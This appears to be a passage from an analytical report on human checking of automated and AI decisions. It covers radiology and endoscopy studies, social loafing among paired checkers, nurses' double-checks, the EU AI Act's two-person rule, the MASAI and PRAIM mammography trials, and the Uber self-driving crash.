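In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes around suspicious areas. None of the four cancers being counted had a box, because the AI had called those X-rays normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on other X-rays, leaving more attention for the ones with these cancers. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every X-ray three times, so practice might explain the improvement.

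### Accountability and payment

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch proposed making people feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The effect of accountability depends largely on what people expect to answer for. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment ordered unnecessary scans for 86.0% of the wrongly flagged patients when they believed the AI's result would stay on file, and for 80.5% when they believed the researchers would delete it. They also missed more cancers when they believed the result would stay on file, though that difference was not statistically significant.

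Bernstein and colleagues think that agreeing with a recorded AI verdict looks like the safer choice if a case later goes to court. An organisation that stores every model draft beside the operator's version may give operators the same incentive to agree, since a disagreement that turns out badly is easy to find. The effect was small, but nobody in the experiment faced real legal risk, and it might be larger in a hospital.

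Paying for accuracy has produced mixed results. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a bonus did not raise raters' overall accuracy, and raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment still did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), having money at stake made people more likely to override AI advice, but they were still less willing to suspend judgment than people who had no AI advice.

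*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Financial incentives had no consistent effect here either. But participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. The requirement made flagging an error more work than letting it pass. The usual one-operator workflow has the same feature, because the analyst who notices a doubtful figure also has to fix it. A firm could let the analyst mark the figure and send the draft back, although someone else would then have to spend time fixing it.

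### Losing the skill to check

An operator's miss rate may also rise after months of working with a model. Bainbridge expected skills to fade when a machine does the work, and a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues gives some evidence of this in medicine. According to Sánchez's summary, the study covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and the researchers looked only at examinations done without it.

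The endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more people in the second group. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for other factors.

The study compared two periods and did not assign anyone at random. Sánchez notes that the season, a longer-term trend or a change in the mix of patients could explain the result. A change in patients seems especially plausible, because those who go without the AI once a centre has it may differ from those who went without it before. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez searched four medical databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured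 skill loss after AI use, but a single person selected the studies and may have missed one.

Even if the loss is real, patients may be better off with the AI. In a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, AI raised the share of patients in whom endoscopists found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A trial by Wang and colleagues with 1,058 patients found an increase from 20.3% to 29.1%. Both increases are larger than the decline in Poland.

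However, overall detection can rise even as the endoscopist gets worse at finding growths that the AI misses. Examinations without AI do not measure that ability directly, because a person may search differently when the AI is running. To find out whether it has declined, a centre would need two tests, one with the AI switched off for randomly chosen patients and one using recordings of growths that the AI failed to mark.

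## Experiments on adding a second person

Warnings and training are meant to make one operator check better. An organisation can also add a second person, and the earlier calculation showed that this removes most of the missed errors if the two people miss them independently. Skitka tested adding a second person in the same flight simulation she had used to compare students with and without an automated aid.

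This time 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, making 48 crews of each kind. Every crew had the aid. Over four flights it failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice six times. In a pair, the pilot handled the joystick and pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped to watch the map and gauges. Skitka told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed the wrong advice 3.25 times out of six (54%). Neither figure differed significantly between one-person and two-person crews. Skitka gives no separate averages for the two kinds of crew, so a modest benefit from the second person could have gone unnoticed. But if a student alone missed 31% of unannounced events, two independent students would both miss only about 10%. With 48 crews of each kind, the study would almost certainly have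 detected a gap that wide.

The co-pilots could not watch the instruments all the time because they also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. A co-pilot who only monitored might have caught more, but in most offices the colleague who checks an analyst's reports has other work too. A co-pilot who noticed a problem also had to tell the pilot. Skitka did not measure what each student looked at, so the co-pilots may have failed to look, or they may have noticed problems that never led to a button press.

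Skitka also varied the instructions. Some crews were told that they could check the aid's advice against the instruments, and others that they had to. A third group was also taught what omission and commission errors are and how to avoid them. The groups averaged 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 commission errors out of six, respectively, and only the third group did significantly better than the other two. Even that group followed wrong advice 43% of the time. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every piece of advice, which made no significant difference.

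None of these measures reduced omission errors. The prompt could hardly have helped, because it appeared only when the aid announced something, and people make omission errors when the aid announces nothing. One published summary of the research says that the training reduced omission errors in students, but the detailed results in Skitka's report show this effect only for commission errors.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues ran a companion study with professional pilots in a NASA simulator. These crews also made both kinds of error, and they showed a "phantom memory" that the researchers had seen in earlier work. After a false engine-fire warning, pilots remembered confirming signs that the simulator had not displayed. But every crew had two pilots, and no pilots flew alone for comparison. The study therefore shows that a second professional does not eliminate these errors, but it cannot show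 whether the second pilot reduced them, which anyone citing two-pilot flight as a model for AI oversight would want to know.

### Why people do less when they share a task

One likely cause is *social loafing*, the tendency to make less effort when sharing a task than when doing it alone. In an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski that Skitka describes, people in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for a common object as they did alone. They also made more than twice as many errors when watching a screen for brief flashes. Karau and Williams explain loafing by what people expect their effort to achieve. If one careful person can do all the checking, a second person has little reason to think that their own care will change the result.

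Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) measured this effort directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, changed coolant and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. Fully checking a diagnosis required clicking on two readings, so the researchers could count the checks.

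Some participants did everything alone. Others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the team's score would count. Partitions stopped them from seeing each other's screens, and they were not allowed to talk.

| Who checked | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 (78%) |
| One member of a pair | 84.6 (59%) |
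| At least one member of a pair | 125.0 (87%) |

Each member of a pair made about 25% fewer checks than a person working alone. Yet people in pairs did not report feeling less motivated or less liable for the result, so asking checkers whether they are still trying would probably not reveal the problem. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more and people in pairs slightly less, so the pairs' early lead had almost vanished after about the first eight minutes.

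Cymek and colleagues go beyond their data when they conclude that adding a partner did not make the system more reliable. The pairs covered 13 more diagnoses than people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment with 36 people could easily miss a real gain of that size. The automation also never failed during the session, so the experiment counted checks, not missed errors.

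*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), a later paper by Cymek, reports two experiments that did include failures. Partners who expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair did no better than one person. Partners who expected to hear how they had performed individually checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and these pairs did better than one person.

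A 25% loss does not have to cancel the benefit of a partner. Let d be the share of failures that one person finds alone. Two partners who each find 0.75d, and miss failures independently, together find

1 − (1 − 0.75d)² = 1.5d − 0.5625d²

This is more than d as long as d is below 8/9, or about 89%. The analyst who catches 70% of errors alone would therefore gain from a colleague even if both loafed this much. Each would catch 52.5%, and together they would catch about 77%, compared with 91% without loafing. Cymek's pairs showed no gain over one person, so either people working alone found nearly all the failures, the partners tended to miss the same ones, or the experiments were too small to detect the gain.

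The result for individual feedback is encouraging because it came without more people or more skill. To give such feedback, a firm would need to seed errors in the work or recheck it later, and would also need to record each person's findings before combining them.

A partner's effect may also depend on who the partner is. In *Redundant systems influences on performance*, Conte and Jacobs gave people a routine error-checking task and varied their position in a system with a backup. They found that the backup could strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on its status. An analyst might take more care over a report that a respected senior colleague will read next, or might assume that the colleague will catch every error.

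### Sagan's argument that more checkers can mean less safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. His paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), describes three ways this can happen.

Sagan calls the first a common-mode error, a fault that makes all the components fail together. His example is an aircraft with spare engines, where an extra engine helps if another one stops but could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. With guards, the equivalent is an insider, since any new recruit could be working for the attackers. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes a DC-10 airliner whose separate hydraulic lines all ran through the same part of the fuselage, where one accident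 destroyed them all. Similarly, a colleague with permission to edit reports could introduce false corrections.

The second mechanism is social shirking, Sagan's term for much the same thing as social loafing. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people reviewed before it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. He suspects that nobody caught the error partly because so many people were checking. The case is consistent with shirking but can't establish it, because nobody knows whether fewer reviewers would have noticed the switches.

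The third is overcompensation. People who feel better protected take more risks, as when drivers with seat belts go faster. An analyst who knows that a colleague will read every report might give the model harder portfolios or double the batch size. Both people could then check as carefully as before and still release more errors.

Sagan illustrated shirking with numbers. One guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off the effectiveness of every guard. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had public data on the size of the effect and that a small change in the assumption gives a very different result. Bunn had each extra guard multiply everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, and then by 0.95, instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The chance that at least one guard does the job then works out as follows:

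| Guards | No shirking | Sagan: subtract 15 points | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't think that each guard becomes useless. The second guard helps in every version. Sagan's figures are therefore an argument against adding a fourth or fifth checker, but not against adding a second person to a one-operator workflow. However, the figures account only for shirking and assume that the guards otherwise fail independently.

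Bunn also points out that extra people can make each person more effective. Some guards at American plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, under which nobody performs a critical task alone. One traitor is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. Bunn advised measuring the effect of numbers in mock attacks. A firm could similarly use seeded errors to compare one checker with two.

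In another reply to Sagan, *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. Engineers call a part redundant when it can do the whole job without the others, but a single guard can't necessarily stop an attack. This objection is weaker for checkers, since one person who spots a wrong figure is usually enough. Yellman thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls, and Carroll argued that the most important effect of redundancy is to make people feel safe.

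*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. In the simulation, adding guards could reduce security because of insiders, while shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation is based on Sagan's hypotheses, not data from real facilities, so it cannot show how often these effects occur in practice. Ghaffarzadegan also kept the capacity to supervise guards fixed as their number grew, so the chance of infiltration was bound to rise.

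### Double-checking medicines in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have had two nurses confirm details such as the patient, the drug and the dose before giving certain medicines, especially to children. In an independent double check, each nurse works out these details without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse tells the other what to expect, for example by saying "this is 5 milligrams of morphine."

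In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these. The policy told nurses not to share details beforehand and included a flow chart of each nurse's role. The nurses nearly always double-checked, but independently for only 36 doses (1.0%). For 3,296 doses (92.5%) the check was primed, meaning that one nurse had shared details with the other beforehand. For the remaining 231 it was incomplete or missing.

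A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared what the observers saw with the patients' records. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without a complete one. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the 95% range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The primed checks had no clear benefit, and there were too few independent checks (36) to assess. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which added up to about 133 hours of nursing time a day across the hospital.

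The results looked better for 1,577 doses where double-checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of them, and these had 29 errors per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so a primed second check is not always useless. Nurses may have asked for help when they felt unsure, which is when a second opinion is most useful. More careful nurses may also have asked more often, and their own care would then explain part of the difference.

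Nurses have practical reasons for priming each other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observation and interviews in children's units, found that primed checks emerged as a way to get the two signatures the rules required. Nurses lacked the time and staff to do more, and some thought a second check unnecessary for a familiar drug. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of 14 studies, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) list further obstacles, including interruptions and crowded medication rooms. They also cite earlier evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation. They warn that many studies count a recorded second check as a completed one, whether or not it was independent.

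This makes older research hard to interpret. For instance, observers in a Finnish hospital watched nurses give 1,058 doses and found substantially fewer errors with double-checking, but the study did not define a double check. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies and found insufficient evidence that two checkers prevent more errors than one. According to Zhao and colleagues, only three of the 13 were good quality. One found a significant benefit, one found none and one measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously.

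Experiments can ensure that a second check takes place. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to single-check or double-check in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check identified planted errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs in the single-check group. The second check helped, but most pairs still missed errors. Four of the single-check pairs double-checked anyway, which probably made the difference look smaller than it was.

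A larger randomised simulation, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026), had 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepare medicines under both methods. Nurses checking alone found 66.3% of the planted errors, and pairs checking independently found 77.7%. If each nurse missed 33.7% of errors and their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 11%, so the pair would find about 89%. The second nurse therefore added only about half the gain expected if misses were unrelated. Swain and Guttmann's formula for high dependence predicts 77.5%, almost exactly the observed figure, even though the nurses were supposed to check separately.

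| Nurses | Errors found by a single check | Errors found by an independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |

All of the benefit came from experienced nurses. The apparent decline among less experienced nurses could easily be chance, but there was also evidence of social loafing. Early-career nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Knowing that someone else would check next seems to have weakened the first check, even though the two checkers did not share answers. Double checking also took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. The researchers suggest that hospitals might gain more by training nurses to check well alone than by requiring two checkers everywhere.

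### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a second person to check the results of remote biometric identification. Systems of this kind identify people from a distance, for example by comparing faces on a security camera with a database. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as passport gates.

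The two-person requirement does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are obvious users of remote identification, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so this exception could remove the second person from some of the most serious cases.

The rule does not yet apply. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including biometric ones, will now apply from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

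The rule's structure is sensible for preventing false matches because both people must confirm an identification, so either can stop a wrong one. If each person would wrongly confirm 30 out of 100 false matches, then by the earlier formulas 9 would lead to action if the checks were independent, and 19 or 20 if the checks were highly dependent. But either person can also reject a correct match. If each does so 5% of the time, two independent people would together reject almost 10% of correct matches.

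The Act also rightly requires the two people to verify the match separately. The Sydney hospital gave much more detailed instructions for separate checks, but its nurses performed them for one dose in a hundred. According to the Act's preamble, automatically logging the two verifications could be enough, and one of the two people may be the system's operator. A log with two names would not show whether the second person studied the images or was told by the first that the match was correct and asked to confirm it.

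Two people who never speak to each other would still both start from the match the system proposed, and in the medical experiments a wrong suggestion misled many readers the same way. An organisation that wanted to do more than the minimum could hide the first person's decision until the second had recorded one. It could also mix known false matches into the work and tell each person how many they had wrongly confirmed, since Cymek's pairs outperformed a single checker only when they expected individual feedback.

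## Breast screening trials with one radiologist and AI

Many European breast-screening programmes use *double reading*, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram and the second finds some cancers that the first overlooked. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than reading by one radiologist. Double reading also doubles the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists, so several programmes have tested whether an AI can replace some of the second readings. The largest randomised trial found no increase in missed cancers, which suggests that two people are not always safer than one person with an AI.

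Programmes combine the two readings in different ways. In Germany, the radiologists read independently, and if either finds something suspicious, the case goes to a meeting for a decision. In the Skåne region of Sweden, the second radiologist sees the first one's verdict, so the second reading is more like the primed checks at the Sydney hospital than an independent check.

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) distinguishes three ways of using AI. It can replace one of the two radiologists, with people settling any disagreement. It can sort cases, so that its score determines how many radiologists read each one. Or it can mark suspicious areas on screen for radiologists, who make all the decisions. Across 13 studies with about a million examinations, screening with AI found about as many cancers as conventional reading. Sorting also reduced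 recalls for further tests by 11%. However, most of these studies simulated the use of AI on old mammograms, so they can't show how radiologists would have reacted to its advice.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested the use of AI in ordinary screening, both to sort examinations and to give radiologists on-screen help. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

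Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. A radiologist who was unsure about a case could refer it to a meeting with colleagues, but one who overlooked a cancer entirely would have had no reason to refer the case.

The main outcome was the number of *interval cancers*, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due. Some of these cancers are new or were invisible on the mammogram, but about 20–30% show highly suspicious signs on the earlier images, according to studies that Lång and colleagues cite. Counting interval cancers therefore reveals some errors that nobody noticed at the time, which an analyst's log of corrections cannot include.

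*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures for detection, recalls and workload come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the numbers of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

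| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
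| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, which they would accept in return for the reduction in work. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Because 18% is below the 20% margin, AI-supported screening narrowly passed the test.

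Lund University announced the result under the heading "Fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance. Hall (2026) reports in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* that Gommers and colleagues note the study was not powered to show superiority.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the miss rate fell from 26.2% to 19.5% mainly because screening found more cancers in the AI group. The trial randomly assigned women to groups of almost equal size, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Chance may explain part of this difference. The rest would be cancers that standard screening would have found in a later round, or that might never have caused symptoms.

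Finding a cancer a few years early can make treatment easier, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The number of lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints did not include deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

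The number of readings fell by 44%, from about 2.1 per woman to 1.2. The trial did not measure the time saved.

### Why one radiologist was enough for most women

An earlier analysis by Lång and colleagues, covering the first 80,000 women, shows where the cancers were in the AI group.

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
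| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

The programme removed the second radiologist from 92% of examinations, but those contained only 36 of the cancers found, or 15%. The meta-analysis suggests that a second radiologist adds about a tenth to the number of cancers that one would find, so removing the second radiologist probably meant missing roughly four cancers. At that stage, 41 more cancers had been found in the AI group than in the control group.

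The calculation is less reassuring for cancers that are hard to see. In earlier studies with the same version of the AI, 87–90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers did. The cancers that radiologists had missed were therefore more likely than the ones they had found to get a score that would now send them to a single reader. This is a coincident failure of the AI and the radiologists, although some of those cancers may not have been visible to anyone.

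Sorting also changes how often a radiologist has a cancer to find. About one in 14 examinations with a score of 10 contained a cancer that the radiologists found. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and Lång and colleagues designed the trial partly around this effect. They expected radiologists who knew the risk to miss fewer cancers in high-risk examinations and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones. By the same reasoning, radiologists would miss a larger share of the cancers in low-scoring examinations, but there were few such cancers.

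Unlike an operator who looks for faults in a draft, the radiologist in MASAI examined the original mammogram, as did the AI, so each could find a cancer that the other had missed. The equivalent for the analyst would be to calculate each client's return from the account records, have a program do the same, and recheck any results that differed. Doing the work twice is more practical in screening, where a reading is short (Lång and colleagues assume about 50 an hour).

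The AI was also a specialised tool, trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries, with cancers confirmed by biopsy. Before the trial began, researchers had measured how its scores related to cancer. A firm that wanted to send only risky drafts to a second checker would need a score that separated right drafts from wrong ones about as well as the AI's score separated examinations with cancer from those without.

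Of the 16 radiologists who took part, 14 had worked in breast imaging for more than five years, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, lists their experience among the limits on applying the result elsewhere, along with the trial's use of one AI system and one type of mammography machine in a single country.

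### The effect of removing the second radiologist

MASAI cannot isolate the effect of removing the second radiologist, because the AI group also differed from the control group in other ways. Its radiologists saw AI risk scores and marks, and had instructions to recall the 1% of women with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If these aids helped a great deal, they could have hidden a real loss from single reading. Measuring that loss would have required a third group with the same AI and two radiologists for every woman.

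Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD by Dembrower and colleagues, comes closer. Two radiologists and an AI all read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers. A meeting of radiologists settled disagreements. The review by Sossavi and colleagues gives these results:

| Readers | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
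| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 4.70 | 2.80% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 4.84 | 3.1% |

With the AI already in place, removing the second radiologist reduced detection by 0.14 cancers per 1,000 women, or about 8 in the whole study, and avoided roughly 170 recalls. The second radiologist was therefore still finding some cancers that the first radiologist and the AI had missed. But a programme limited to two readers would have found 11 more cancers with one radiologist and the AI than with two radiologists. These figures count only cancers found at screening, so they do not show how many each combination missed.

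### When the AI is right and people overrule it

An AI can make up for a radiologist's oversight only if someone acts on its flag. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, consensus meetings in ScreenTrustCAD recalled 14.2% of women flagged by one radiologist alone and 4.6% of those flagged by the AI alone. Yet 22% of the recalled women flagged by the AI alone had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged by one radiologist alone.

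For every 1,000 women flagged by the AI alone, the meetings led to 46 recalls and about 10 detected cancers, compared with 142 recalls and about 5 cancers for every 1,000 flagged by one radiologist alone. Participants in the meetings seem to have required more evidence before acting on the AI's warnings, and they may have dismissed some correct ones.

In the British study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader with an AI for past mammograms from 50,000 women. Pairs of readers arbitrated disputed cases, deciding whether to recall the woman. The final results were no worse than with two human readers, but the number of arbitrations rose by 53%.

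The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or developed it by the next screening round. The first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the cancers that later appeared between screenings, but only 8.8% were still marked for recall after arbitration. In 36 of the 84 women whose cancer location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so a careful arbitrator would have had good reason to reject the mark.

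Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested more directly how a second reader treats an AI's findings. Five radiologists and a commercial AI marked suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four other radiologists then reviewed every woman's images together with the marks of one first reader, which was the AI in about half the cases, chosen at random. The researchers also randomized whether to disclose who or what had made the marks.

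After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. In Dratsch's experiment, by contrast, radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions. One reason may be that Dratsch's participants began with ten correct suggestions, whereas the second readers here had read a summary of the AI's common failures. The AI's errors may also have been easier to spot. Most of the advantage came from dismissing the AI's false alarms. The second readers dismissed 63% of those caused by large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those caused by benign lumps.

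Disclosing the first reader's identity raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%. Sossavi and colleagues attribute this to revealing that the first reader was an AI, but the figures also include cases in which radiologists learned that the first reader was a colleague. They therefore do not isolate the effect of knowing about the AI.

The second readers also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI and none by a human first reader. The AI raised many more false alarms than the radiologists did, and a reader who dismisses many wrong marks may dismiss a correct one too. Distrust of AI cannot fully explain the dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases nobody had told the second readers where the marks came from.

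Because of these dismissals, fewer cancers were detected when the AI read first. The AI and the human first readers had found almost the same share of cancers (83.6% and 84.3%), but after the second reading the figures were 85.2% with the AI first and 90.7% with a radiologist first. Counting each breast separately, second readers also missed 32 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had left unmarked, whether the first reader was the AI or a person.

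The experiment is a weak guide to how often such errors happen in practice. More than a third of the women had cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. The radiologists also raised so many false alarms that, at normal cancer rates, they would have recalled 17% to 21% of women, compared with about 2% in MASAI.

### AI in routine German screening

The PRAIM study examined AI in routine use at 12 German screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed data from 461,818 women screened between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. At least one of them used it for 260,739 women.

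The AI tagged more than half of all examinations as "normal", and radiologists could see this tag in their list of cases before reading. It also had a "safety net" for highly suspicious examinations, which warned the radiologist only after they had judged the images to be clear. The warning showed the suspicious area, and the radiologist could then change the verdict or keep it.

After statistical adjustment, the programme found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Much of the difference in detection comes from the adjustment, since the unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer for the "normal" cases and their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues checked their correction for this in several ways and got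 similar answers, but a statistical correction cannot give the same assurance as random assignment.

The safety net is the clearest example of an AI correcting a person. Radiologists saw 2,233 of its warnings and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Because the warning came after the radiologist's verdict, it could not influence the first look at the images. The study does not yet show how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct.

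The "normal" tag may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations with this tag. In the comparison group, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, but their viewer did not show the tag. At that rate, the AI group would have found about 36. The difference is close to what chance could produce, and radiologists' choice of viewer may also have affected it. But it is also what we would expect if people look less carefully at images they believe to be clear. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those without a tag or a safety-net warning. The number of cancers missed this way, if any, was much smaller than the number found through the safety net.

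Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. The workload would have fallen by more than half. The 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag would have gone undetected at that screening, and doctors would have discovered the AI's mistakes only when the women developed symptoms or came back for their next mammogram.

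## Investigations of real work left to one person

The Swedish screening researchers removed the second radiologist from most examinations and compared the results with a control group. Companies that cut a process from two people to one rarely make such a comparison. Outsiders usually don't learn how well the remaining operator was checking until something goes badly wrong.

In autumn 2017, Uber went from two operators to one in the cars it was testing on public roads. About five months later, one of the cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained video of the operator, the car's sensor data and Uber's reasons for the change. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is therefore an unusually detailed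 account of one person supervising a machine.

### From two operators to one

Uber was testing modified Volvos that drove themselves along mapped routes, at first with two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat watched the road and stood ready to take over. The one in the passenger seat used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events, such as an unexpected manoeuvre. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, this second person also called out road signs, helped to navigate and kept in touch with the base.

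Uber gave both jobs to the driver in September and October 2017, after fitting the cars with a tablet for taking notes. The company told investigators that the tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars.

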